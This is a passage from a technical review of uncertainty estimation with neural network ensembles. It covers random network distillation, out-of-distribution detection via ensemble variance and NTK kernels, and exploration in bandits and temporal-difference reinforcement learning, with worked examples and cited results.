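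The two methods differ more when the networks learn features. An ensemble that learns to recognise digits by shape may become insensitive to colour, so its members agree on a digit in an unfamiliar colour. The RND predictor learns features for copying a random function, which usually depends on colour, so its error on that digit could remain high. In a feature-learning limit, the ensemble variance goes to zero everywhere, but the RND error does not if the random target's outputs do not shrink to zero as well. Zanger and colleagues leave open how the two quantities are related at finite width.

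The scale of the inputs also matters. Burda and colleagues standardise each input dimension and clip the result to between −5 and 5, because the target's frozen weights cannot adapt to the data. Otherwise, the target's outputs may hardly vary between inputs. In the one-point example with biases, training leaves 65% of the initial variance at an input orthogonal to x₁ when inputs have length one. When all inputs are ten times shorter, only 2% remains, because the biases dominate and the network processes the two inputs almost identically. The same happens to an ensemble in the NTK limit, but networks that learn features can partly compensate during training.

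*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also reports that initialising the target is a serious practical difficulty, and that the novelty signal fades as the predictor adapts. Some fading is correct, since σ²(x) should shrink as data accumulate near x, but it is a fault when the predictor also matches the target closely where networks trained on the labels would still disagree. The theorem cannot be used to determine how often this happens in reinforcement learning, because it assumes a fixed training set, whereas an agent's data change as it explores.

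## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

A network trained to sort handwritten digits into ten classes will also put a picture of a shoe into one of them, sometimes with high confidence. An input like the shoe, which comes from a different distribution than the training data, is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The predictions of networks with different starting weights differ more away from the training data, so the ensemble variance gives a test for OOD inputs that needs no examples of them. How well the test works depends on which inputs count as far from the data under the variance formula.

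### Scores and thresholds

1. Train M networks from independent random weights.
2. Compute σ̂²(x) for held-out inputs from the training distribution, averaging over the outputs if there are several.
3. Choose a threshold, such as the value that 95% of these inputs fall below.
4. Flag any new input whose variance is above the threshold.

The second step needs held-out inputs because the predictions of converged networks have zero variance at the training inputs. A threshold taken from the training set would flag almost every new input.

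To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. If three in-distribution inputs have variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs have variances of 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs usually get the lower score.

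The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It therefore doesn't change with the scale of the starting weights, which multiplies every variance by the same factor, or with the factor of two between the RND error and the ensemble variance. Sampling noise can change the order. In the one-point example, an ensemble of five ranks the inputs at 60° and 90° in the wrong order 37% of the time, so its AUROC on a test with those two variances would be 0.63, compared with 1 for an infinite ensemble. Ten independent outputs per network would raise the AUROC of the ensemble of five to 0.87.

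A test with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold flags 5% of ordinary inputs, about 98% of the flagged inputs are ordinary, even if the test catches every OOD input.

### Direction and length

For the bias-free ReLU network with one training point x₁, the variance at x depends only on the length of x and its angle to x₁. The variance hardly changes beyond 90°, so an input at a right angle to x₁ has nearly the same variance as one pointing the opposite way. It also grows with the square of the length, so an input of length two at 30° from x₁ has a variance of 0.92, the same as an input of length one at a right angle. The length of an image's input vector partly reflects brightness or contrast, so a bright or high-contrast image of something familiar can have as high a variance as a dull image of something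 new.

The extreme case is the ray through each training input, where the variance is zero. If the OOD inputs in a test are training images at half brightness, they all have zero variance, while new images from the training distribution have positive variance. The AUROC is then 0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Adding biases makes the variance at rescaled copies of the training input nonzero, but the response is still weak. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the variance for one training point when the network's biases start at zero and are trained. In the one-point example, such biases give a variance of ((c−1)/2)² at cx₁. The half-brightness copy therefore has a variance of 0.0625, about the same as a full-brightness image 15° from x₁.

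In the star-shaped toy problem, kernel noise varied with the angle to the data, and functional noise varied with the distance. The one-point calculation explains why kernel noise depends on angle for short inputs. Each hidden unit that is active at both x and x₁ adds vⱼ² to the tangent kernel through its bias, along with terms that grow with the lengths of the inputs. When the inputs are short, only vⱼ² matters, and whether a unit is active at both inputs depends only on their directions. Among short inputs, kernel noise therefore gives the same score to near and distant points in the same direction.

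### Exact inference gives no guarantee

Exact Bayesian posteriors can fail in the same way, as Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* The mismatch between K and Θ, which prevents an ordinary ensemble from being a Bayesian posterior, is therefore not the only possible cause of these failures. Their thought experiment has only two hypotheses, functions g and h that differ at every input. If the data come from g, a few observations are enough to rule out h. A Bayesian is then certain everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the data. Exact inference produces disagreement far from the data only if the prior includes functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

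In a Gaussian process the kernel settles this. The posterior variance is

k(x,x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x,xᵢ),

where the weights βᵢ(x) depend on x and the training inputs. A common choice of k is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x−x′‖²/2ℓ²), which depends only on the distance between the inputs and a length scale ℓ. Its first term is 1 everywhere. Its second term resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common inputs near x are by adding up a bump centred on each training point. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which is what an OOD detector needs.

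The following table compares this kernel, with ℓ = 1, to two ReLU ensembles trained on the single point x₁, which has length one.

| Input | Ensemble, no biases | Ensemble, trained biases that start at zero | Posterior with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x₁ | 0 | 0.063 | 0.221 |
| 10x₁ | 0 | 20.3 | 1.000 |
| Length 1, at a right angle | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.865 |
| Length 10, at a right angle | 92.4 | 93.9 | 1.000 |

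With the RBF kernel, the variance at 10x₁ is the highest possible, because the point is nine units from the data. In the network without biases, the variance at that point is zero.

The density analogy is loose even for the RBF kernel. Without observation noise, the variance is zero at every training input, even outliers, so it measures whether the training data cover a region rather than how densely they do. The results also depend on the choice of length scale ℓ. If ℓ is very small, every new digit counts as OOD, and if it is very large, almost nothing does.

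D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that the analogy fails for ReLU networks because the prior variance K(x,x) is not constant and K(x,x′) does not behave like a function of distance. On points drawn from two Gaussian clusters in a plane, the RBF posterior's uncertainty follows the shape of the clusters, but that of an infinitely wide ReLU network does not. Networks of moderate width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behave like the infinite ones, so approximate inference does not explain the failure.

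Both defects disappear for bias-free ReLU networks if all inputs have the same norm, because K(x,x) is then constant and K(x,x′) falls steadily as the distance between the inputs grows. Rescaling the inputs to a common norm before training should therefore make the variance a more sensible OOD score, although it discards any information in the norms. Changing the activation can also help. D'Angelo and Henning show that a network with one hidden layer of cosine units has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and that its uncertainty on the two clusters looks the same as the RBF kernel's. This evidence comes from two-dimensional data, and they warn that the density estimate probably becomes much worse as the dimension grows.

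They also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on images, using pairs of MNIST digits as two-class problems with 1,000 training images each. The highest variance for a test digit was much greater than the lowest variance for a picture of clothing, so the two groups overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly. However, one extreme image from each group is not enough to show that the detector is poor.

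Their argument concerns Bayesian posteriors, but it also applies to ordinary ensembles in the NTK limit. The ensemble variance is never below the posterior variance under K, and for bias-free ReLU networks it depends on angle and length in the same way.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable predictions

A kernel that detects OOD inputs well may predict less accurately than one that detects them poorly. D'Angelo and Henning compare two Gaussian processes on data from a periodic function, one with the RBF kernel and one with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel, and the data were more probable under it. But its uncertainty stays low arbitrarily far from the data, because the data determine the function in every later period.

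Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector is for. If the function really is periodic, the distant predictions are correct and there is no reason to reject them. If the aim is to detect that the inputs have changed, perhaps because a sensor has moved, the periodic model misses the change completely. Variance can help avoid unreliable predictions without being much use for detecting changes in the inputs.

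Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend this objection to supervised detectors in general. They argue that uncertainty-based methods conflate high uncertainty with being OOD, and that feature-distance methods conflate large distances with being OOD. They find that the resulting errors are irreducible, and that larger models, more data and a better representation of epistemic uncertainty do not remove the mismatch. For example, high epistemic variance may be appropriate for an unusual but genuine handwritten 7, even though it is in-distribution.

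Standard benchmarks can miss these errors because they test only a few OOD datasets, while OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution. D'Angelo and Henning propose generating inputs with low variance and checking whether they resemble the training data. In a network without biases, this test would easily find darkened training images. The test is difficult to apply to images, where even the search for low-variance inputs covers hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

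### Classification with squared error

Most OOD benchmarks use classifiers, but the closed-form variance applies to networks trained with squared error. He and colleagues and Kobayashi and colleagues therefore treat classification as regression in some or all of their experiments. Each target is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and Kobayashi and colleagues shift it to have mean zero. The network's ten outputs are not probabilities, so He and colleagues convert them by dividing by a temperature fitted on held-out data and applying a softmax.

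The scale of the training targets affects how large the ensemble's variance is relative to its mean. In their Bayesian ensembles, He and colleagues multiply the one-hot targets by a tuned constant κ to match the scale of the fixed random function δ, and they found that κ can trade performance on familiar data against performance on unfamiliar data. In the NTK limit, κ doesn't change the variance at any input, so it has no effect on the variance's AUROC. It does affect the final class probabilities, which depend on both the variance and the mean.

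Squared error can also reduce accuracy. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ensembles of eight WideResNets, a large convolutional architecture, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with squared error. Accuracy was about 90% after ten passes through the data with cross-entropy and about 78% after thirty passes with squared error. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, was 0.830 with cross-entropy and 0.739 with squared error. Some of the gap may come from using the same learning rate for both losses, but squared error, the loss that the theory covers, performed clearly worse in this experiment.

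The closed-form variance does not depend on the targets, so an ensemble trained to tell odd digits from even ones has the same variance at every input as one trained on all ten classes, provided the training images are the same. In the NTK limit, an image therefore counts as unfamiliar when its pixels, as measured by the kernels, are unlike those of the training images, whether or not it shows an object from an unknown class.

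### Removing one source of noise

Functional and kernel noise flag different inputs, so removing one of them might improve detection. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by training ordinary ensembles and ensembles with only one of the two noise sources. The table gives their results for five fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST and five convolutional networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, both with squared error.

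| Trained on | OOD dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Functional noise only | Kernel noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| MNIST | EMNIST (other handwritten characters) | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
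| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.791 |

On MNIST, the ensemble with functional noise only has the highest AUROC on every dataset, followed by the ordinary ensemble and then the ensemble with kernel noise only. Accuracy follows the same order, at 97.5%, 95.7% and 94.4%, so the better AUROC may partly reflect a better fit to the data.

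For networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing either source made detection worse on every dataset, though removing functional noise lowered the AUROC on SVHN by only 0.003. The variance barely distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN or CIFAR-100 in any version. With functional noise only, the AUROC on SVHN was below 0.5, so the networks disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images. One possible cause is that photographs of house numbers often have low contrast, since functional noise grows with the norm of the input.

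The theory predicted the behaviour of real networks fairly well in the experiments on small datasets. For convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, linearised ensembles had AUROCs within 0.03 of those trained by gradient descent, for every version and every OOD dataset. In this setting, an ensemble with only kernel noise detected SVHN images better than the ordinary one (0.567 against 0.532, linearised) but LSUN images much worse (0.693 against 0.809). Which source of noise to remove therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, which is usually unknown in advance.

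For WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, removing the functional noise improved detection on most OOD datasets, the opposite of the MNIST result. With cross-entropy training, the gain was 0.001 when CIFAR-100 was the OOD dataset, and Kobayashi and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.2. When they trained on CIFAR-100 with squared error, removing the kernel noise gave the best scores on LSUN, TinyImageNet and another set of scenes, 0.008 to 0.014 above the ordinary ensemble. They acknowledge that these networks are probably far from the regime the theory describes. The experiments show that noise in the starting weights still affects the trained ensemble, but they don't provide a rule for improving a detector.

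### Ensembles with the larger NTKGP variance

He and colleagues tested NTKGP ensembles, which have larger variance than ordinary ensembles, on three kinds of distribution shift. They scored both the predictions and their confidence, but did not report AUROCs.

The first dataset contains flight delays from 2008, in date order. He and colleagues trained on the first 700,000 flights and tested on five blocks of 100,000, the first immediately after the training period and the last beginning at flight 5 million. The networks also predicted a noise variance for each flight. The NTKGP ensembles had slightly worse log-likelihoods than ordinary ensembles when there was little or no shift, and better ones as the shift grew. Ensembles did better on the block starting at flight 4 million than on the earlier one starting at 3 million, which they attribute to a seasonal effect. Over all five blocks together,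 the NTKGP ensembles had lower error at every level of confidence, and the advantage was greatest for the most confident predictions.

The second test used networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on MNIST. The networks were tested on the MNIST test set mixed with NotMNIST, which contains letters in various typefaces. Every prediction on a letter counted as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, ensembles of ten NTKGP networks made over 15% fewer errors than the other methods, because they were much less confident about the letters. Their error on the digits was about 0.2% higher. The results also closely matched the exact infinite-width NTKGP predictions, so the limit was informative at a width of 200 on this task.

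The third test paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN and used ten-layer convolutional networks. The NTKGP ensembles had among the lowest error rates on CIFAR-10, but they did not clearly differ from the other methods in how they handled SVHN images.

The gain on NotMNIST does not necessarily mean that the NTKGP ensemble ranks inputs better. In the one-point example, its variance is more than twice that of the ordinary ensemble at 60° and 90°, but both variances rise with the angle over that range. For inputs of equal length, the two ensembles would therefore have almost the same AUROC in that range, even though the NTKGP ensemble is much less confident at large angles. A larger variance helps users who read the confidence directly, but it helps much less when they rank inputs by variance and choose a threshold on held-out data.

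### Ensembles and single networks

Zanger and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with methods that need one extra network. They trained small residual network classifiers on each of four datasets of small greyscale images (MNIST, FashionMNIST, KMNIST and NotMNIST). For each training dataset, the OOD data were the other three datasets and a distorted version of the training dataset, with random changes to brightness and contrast and some patches blanked out. The table gives the average AUROC over the four training datasets and ten random seeds.

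| Method | Images used besides the training set | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | None | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | None | 0.940 |
| RND | None | 0.944 |
| Contextual similarity distillation | None | 0.966 |
| Same, with augmentation | Altered copies of the training images | 0.982 |
| Same, with test-domain data | Unlabelled images from the evaluation distribution | 0.986 |

Three approximate Bayesian methods did worse than any of these. Dropout reached 0.857, sampling from the posterior 0.832, and a Gaussian approximation around one solution 0.814.

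The fourth row is the relevant comparison with ensembles, and there a single network beat an ensemble of 15. The last two rows are not a fair comparison. The final variant learns from unlabelled images of the kind on which it is then tested. A hospital might have such images, but they would not be available for detecting unforeseen inputs. The variant with augmentation uses only training images, but its alterations include random changes of brightness and contrast over the same range as in the distorted test set, so part of its gain may come from training on that distortion.

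Tuning may account for some of that lead. Zanger and colleagues chose the learning rates and other settings of all the methods by average AUROC on one task, with FashionMNIST as the training set and the other three datasets as OOD data. The lead over the ensemble of 15 was about 0.04 on that task and between 0.01 and 0.03 on the tasks they did not use for tuning, where they trained on the other three datasets.

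Going from 3 networks to 15 raised the average AUROC by 0.017, when the 3-network ensemble was 0.077 short of a perfect score. Adding networks reduces sampling noise, so most of the ensemble's remaining errors probably come from how disagreement ranks the inputs. The kernel argument of Henning and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, because an infinite ensemble has no sampling noise but keeps the same notion of distance between inputs.

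In theory, RND should match an infinite ensemble, and its average was close to that of an ensemble of 15 networks. RND was better when the training set was FashionMNIST (0.939 against 0.919) or NotMNIST (0.955 against 0.940), and the ensemble was better when it was MNIST (0.953 against 0.947) or KMNIST (0.947 against 0.935). The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the random target had fewer hidden layers than the predictor, and the classifiers had wider layers than either.

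### Graph networks that hardly disagree

Ensembles of graph neural networks are a harder case, because their members may hardly disagree. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected objects, such as roads or atoms. In the most common type, called a message-passing network, each layer updates the representation of each object by combining it with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members converged to nearly the same function whatever their starting weights.

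They measured an ensemble's benefit by how much more probability it gave to the correct test answers than a single network did. In earlier work on images, the increase was about 20%. On graphs it was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression. The best case was 14%, with a wide margin of error. For most of the regression datasets, the ensemble's mean combined with only its members' average noise variance scored nearly as well as the full ensemble, so the improvement came from a better mean prediction and disagreement between members added little.

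The networks had different weights. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse predictions than a single member did, which would be surprising if the weights were close together. Vieira and colleagues conclude that different weights produced almost the same outputs.

They explain the agreement with a bound for predictions about individual nodes. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between the two predictions. Let ρ be the average energy of the trained networks, and E_min the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels. If every network fits the labels exactly, the total variance V over all nodes satisfies

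V ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ.

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, the matrix that defines the energy, after removing the rows and columns of the labelled nodes. The average energy ρ is the energy of the mean prediction plus the average energy of the deviations from it. The mean fits the labels, so its energy is at least E_min. The deviations are zero at labelled nodes, so their average energy is at least λV. Therefore ρ ≥ E_min + λV, which rearranges to the bound.

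For example, in a chain of nodes with labels at both ends and one unlabelled node between them, λ is 2, and the variance is at most half of the spare energy ρ − E_min. With nine unlabelled nodes, λ is about 0.098, and the total variance can be up to about ten times the spare energy. Message passing makes neighbouring predictions similar, which tends to keep ρ low and allow little disagreement.

Message passing makes connected nodes close under the kernel, so a label at one node largely determines the predictions at its neighbours. This is sensible if the true values vary smoothly over the graph. The bound only partly explains the agreement, because it doesn't guarantee that ρ, which depends on training, is small. It also covers only predictions about nodes, while the same agreement appeared on two molecule datasets where the network makes one prediction for the whole graph.

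The clearest failure was on a road network, where the task was to predict traffic speeds between sensors. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 2.39 (lower is better), compared with 0.98 for a Gaussian process on the graph and 1.37 for a constant prediction with constant variance. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant, but its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the sensors, where it should have been lowest. A single network scored 2.51, so most of the overconfidence came from the individual networks, and their disagreement was too small to correct it.

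Vieira and colleagues measured likelihood and calibration, not out-of-distribution detection. A variance that is too small can still rank inputs correctly, but two of their results suggest that the ranking is also weak. On the road network, the variance did not grow with distance from the sensors. On deliberately shifted data from two other datasets, where errors were larger, the ensemble improved likelihood over a single network by less than 3%.

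## Exploration in bandits and reinforcement learning

Some learners choose their own data, unlike an out-of-distribution detector, which receives its inputs from elsewhere. The simplest example is a bandit problem. In each round the learner picks one action, sees the reward for that action alone, and aims to maximise its total reward over many rounds. A learner that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward can settle on a mediocre one, because it never collects the data that would correct an underestimate of a better action. It therefore needs to estimate its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty in its predictions that comes from having little data. Observation noise is not a reason to explore, because an action whose reward depends on a coin flip stays unpredictable however often the learner tries it.

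An ensemble offers two ways to act on its disagreement:

- Optimism. Pick the action with the highest value of f̄(x) + βσ(x), where β sets how much an uncertain action gains.
- Sampling. Pick one member at random and take the action that this member rates highest.

The sampling rule approximates Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. The two are identical if the members are fresh draws from the posterior.

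### A bandit with three actions

This example again uses the bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer. The actions A, B and C are unit vectors in a plane, with B 60° to one side of A and C 90° to the other. The learner has tried A once and received a reward of 0.8. The closed-form mean and variance for one training point then give the following results.

| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 1 s.d. | Mean + 2 s.d. | Share of networks that rate it highest |
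|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 51% |
| B | 0.377 | 0.805 | 1.182 | 1.987 | 27% |
| C | 0.127 | 0.961 | 1.089 | 2.050 | 22% |

Optimism repeats A when β is below about 0.53, picks B when β = 1, and picks C when β is above about 1.6. Sampling repeats A about half the time.

If A's reward had been −0.8, the means of B and C would be −0.377 and −0.127, and optimism with β = 1 would pick C. The standard deviations would be exactly the same, because in the NTK limit the variance depends on which actions the learner has tried and not on their rewards. Rewards therefore affect the choice only through the mean. With A's original reward, trying B next lowers the standard deviation at C from 0.961 to 0.943, whatever B's reward is. If B's reward is 0.2, the optimistic value of C is 1.10 and the learner tries C. If B's reward is 1.5, the optimistic value of C is 0.87 and the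 learner stays with B.

If the learner records A's reward as 80 cents instead of 0.8 dollars, the means become 80, 37.7 and 12.7 while the standard deviations stay below one, and both rules repeat A forever. Optimism can compensate with a larger β. Sampling has no β, so its only control is the scale of the initial outputs relative to the rewards.

### Noisy rewards and small ensembles

The ensemble variance is zero at every action the learner has tried, which understates the uncertainty when rewards are noisy. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, with all other rewards zero. If the first trial of A gives 1 and the first trial of B gives 0, the learner keeps choosing A, and its prediction for A falls towards 0.5. Its prediction for B stays at zero with zero variance, so it never tries B again. Training the networks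 on noisy copies of the targets with a weight penalty, as Osband and colleagues do, restores the missing variance. With noise of variance 0.5, the NTKGP variance at an action is 0.400 after one trial and 0.049 after ten.

Small ensembles cause a different problem under the sampling rule. In the three-action example with noise-free rewards, all five members of an ensemble rate A highest with probability 0.51⁵, or about 3%. The learner then repeats A forever, even if B has a higher reward, because seeing the same reward again does not change the predictions. The variance formula does not apply here because it assumes that the training inputs are independent of the starting weights, which in this case determined the actions the learner tried. When a member's initial estimate for an action is too high, the learner tries that action and corrects the estimate, but an estimate that is too low prompts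 no trial. The remaining errors are therefore more often underestimates, and the members can agree on them.

*Ensemble Sampling* (2017), an early analysis of the sampling rule, warns that such dependencies may hurt performance. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) identifies them as the reason the method went so long without a proof, since only the algorithm controls the distribution of the members given the past.

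### How many members sampling needs

Theorists judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best action. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round goes to zero. The proofs so far for ensemble sampling concern linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of d known features.

The 2017 analysis bounded the regret by that of Thompson sampling plus an error term proportional to the number of rounds T, but later work found technical problems in the argument. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) proved a bound equal to the regret bound of exact Thompson sampling plus a term that shrinks as the ensemble grows. For this bound to match that of Thompson sampling, the ensemble needs about KT/d members, where K is the number of actions and d the number of features. With 100 actions,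 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is 100,000 networks, too many for the ensemble to be a practical substitute for exact Thompson sampling.

The 2023 paper reduced the ensemble size to order d log T, about 92 in the same example before constants, but with a weaker regret bound of order (d log T)^(5/2)·√T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) kept that ensemble size and improved the bound to d^(3/2)·√T up to logarithms, which matches Thompson sampling. Earlier proofs reached this rate only by having the learner use the best prediction over all members, a form of optimism that requires searching over the actions for every member in every round. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (September 2026) gave a bound of order d√(T log K) when each round offers K actions fixed in advance, which is better when log K is smaller than d.

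None of these results transfers directly to deep networks. A wide network is linear in its weights, but d is then the number of weights, so the theorems would require more ensemble members than the network has weights.

### Neural bandits and their guarantees

The neural bandit algorithms with regret guarantees avoid a standing ensemble. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, train one network on the rewards seen so far, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. For each available action they draw a reward from a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output and whose variance is a multiple of

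σ²(x) = λ g(x)ᵀU⁻¹g(x)/m.

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, m is the width, λ is the penalty strength, and U is λI plus the sum of g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ/m over the actions taken. The learner takes the action with the highest sampled value. Apart from scaling, AdaptNTK later used the same posterior variance for interatomic potentials. The network is initialised to output zero for every input, so its random initial weights add nothing to the mean.

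Their theorem bounds the regret by order d̃√T up to logarithms. The effective dimension d̃ is a measure of how many directions the tangent kernel distinguishes among the actions on offer:

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ)/log(1 + TK/λ),

where H is the tangent kernel matrix over all TK actions that the learner ever sees. The theorem assumes bounded expected rewards, noise with light tails, inputs of length one, and a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of H above zero. It also needs an enormous width. One of the conditions grows as T¹³, so 1,000 rounds call for at least 10³⁹ hidden units, give or take a constant. Zhang and colleagues used a width of 100 in their experiments and attribute the gap to the limits of current NTK theory.

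The regret bound can also be too large to be informative. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that it grows at least in proportion to T for some reward functions, and for every reward function if λ₀ stays constant. The second result follows from the definition of d̃. Each of the TK eigenvalues is at least λ₀, so d̃ is at least TK log(1 + λ₀/λ)/log(1 + TK/λ). With λ₀ = 0.1, λ = 1, four actions and 1,000 rounds, d̃ is at least about 46 and d̃√T at least about 1,450. Total regret cannot exceed 2,000 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the factors omitted here push the bound well past that. If λ₀ shrinks as more actions arrive, d̃ may stay small, but the required network width grows as λ₀⁻⁴. This weakness applies only to the guarantee, and the algorithm may still explore well.

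The matrix U has a row for every weight, so in practice people keep only its diagonal, an approximation the theorem does not cover. Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*, avoid the matrix by using the networks of He and colleagues. For every choice they draw new starting weights, add the fixed random function δ, train on all rewards so far with a weight penalty, and take the input where the trained function is highest. To choose a batch of B inputs, they repeat this B times. Because each network is new, its starting weights had no influence on the earlier choices, which avoids the problem of the five members that all favour A. Each choice requires a full training run.

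In the limit, they treat each trained function as a draw from the NTKGP posterior. However, their loss fits the observed rewards without adding fresh noise, so the trained functions vary less than posterior draws would. With one training point and noise of variance 0.5, the variance at that point is 0.08 instead of 0.40. Adding fresh noise to the rewards would make the draws exact.

Dai and colleagues' regret bound for infinitely wide networks assumes that the true reward function is drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The bound is of order √T times the square root of the maximum information gain, the most that T observations can reveal about the function. For the NTK in d dimensions, this gain grows as T^((d−1)/d), so the regret bound grows as T^(1−1/(2d)). This is slower than T, as the theorem requires, but only slightly slower in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the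 bound on average regret per round takes about a million times as many rounds. The batch version also needs a starting phase of about (B−1)ᵈ rounds, in which the learner repeatedly picks the input with the highest variance, without using any rewards. Dai and colleagues nonetheless report that their method beat ordinary Gaussian process bandits on practical tuning and control problems, so the bounds are a poor guide to performance here too.

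*Empirical analysis of representation learning and exploration in neural kernel bandits* (2021) uses the kernels of infinitely wide networks in place of trained networks, on standard tabular datasets and a synthetic problem that requires exploration. The kernel methods beat earlier ones on most tasks, with the clearest gains when there were few features or the rewards were highly non-linear. No single predictive distribution was best everywhere, but the NTKGP with Thompson sampling was the most robust to changes in difficulty and the need for exploration. The study also tried Student's t processes, which address sensitivity to the units of reward by rescaling the Gaussian variance according to how large the observed rewards are relative to the prior.

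Training language models from human feedback is also a bandit-like problem, since each question put to a person costs money. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model of about nine billion parameters predicts which response people will prefer. An ensemble on top of it combines 100 small trainable networks with 100 small fixed random networks that serve as priors, and the disagreement among its members guides which responses to show people. The ensemble accounts for a tiny fraction of the parameters. Its members share everything below the head, so, as with LoRA ensembles, their disagreement doesn't capture uncertainty about the shared features.

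### Value functions learn from their own predictions

An action in a bandit affects only the immediate reward, but in reinforcement learning it also affects the next state, so the agent aims to maximise the sum of future rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let x be a state-action pair, and let x′ be the next state paired with the action the policy chooses there. The value f(x) is the expected sum of rewards from x onward under the policy, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for a discount factor γ below one. On average, f(x) = r + γf(x′), where r is the immediate reward.

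Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network on this equation by moving f(x) towards r + γf(x′), treating that target as a constant when taking gradients. The targets contain the network's own predictions and change as it trains, so the supervised solution f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)) no longer applies.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* derives the replacement. Let X be the observed pairs, X′ the pairs that follow them, and r the vector of rewards. Define the TD error

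δₜ = fₜ(X) − γfₜ(X′) − r.

In the NTK limit, gradient flow with learning rate η changes the output at any x at the rate −ηΘ(x,X)δₜ. Applying this to X and to X′ gives

dδₜ/dt = −ηAδₜ, with A = Θ(X,X) − γΘ(X′,X),

so δₜ = e^(−ηAt)δ₀. Integrating the rate at x from zero to infinity leaves

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) − γΘ(X′,X))⁻¹(r + γf₀(X′) − f₀(X)).

With γ = 0, this is the supervised formula with the rewards as targets. The mean over initialisations is Θ(x,X)A⁻¹r. The remaining term is a weighted sum of the initial outputs at x, X and X′, so it is Gaussian, and the rewards again do not appear explicitly in its variance. The variance depends on the transitions and the policy through X′, so under a greedy policy the rewards affect it indirectly.

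The solution exists only if training converges, and to ensure this *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* assumes that A is positive definite. This condition depends on the transitions, unlike the matching condition on Θ(X,X) in supervised learning. Suppose there is a single transition, from x₁ to a next pair that points in the same direction but is c times as long. For the bias-free ReLU network, A is then 2 − 2γc, which with γ = 0.9 is negative once c exceeds 1.11. The error grows exponentially, because each correction at x₁ raises the target more than the prediction. Such divergence is a familiar failure of TD learning in practice and is not caused by infinite width. Keeping the gradients at all inputs equally long, for example with layer normalisation, makes it less likely.

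In a second single-transition example, the next pair lies 60° from x₁ at the same length, and γ = 0.9. After training, the variance is 1.58 at x₁ and 1.95 at the next pair, whereas ordinary regression on the same input would give 0 and 0.648. The networks exactly fit the one equation they have, but it only ties the value of x₁ to the value of an untried pair. The variance at the next pair rises above its starting value of 1 because a network that starts too high there sets too high a target for x₁, and raising the output at x₁ raises the output at the next pair further. If the data also contained the next pair, and the episode ended there, both variances would be zero.

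### Value uncertainty from one network

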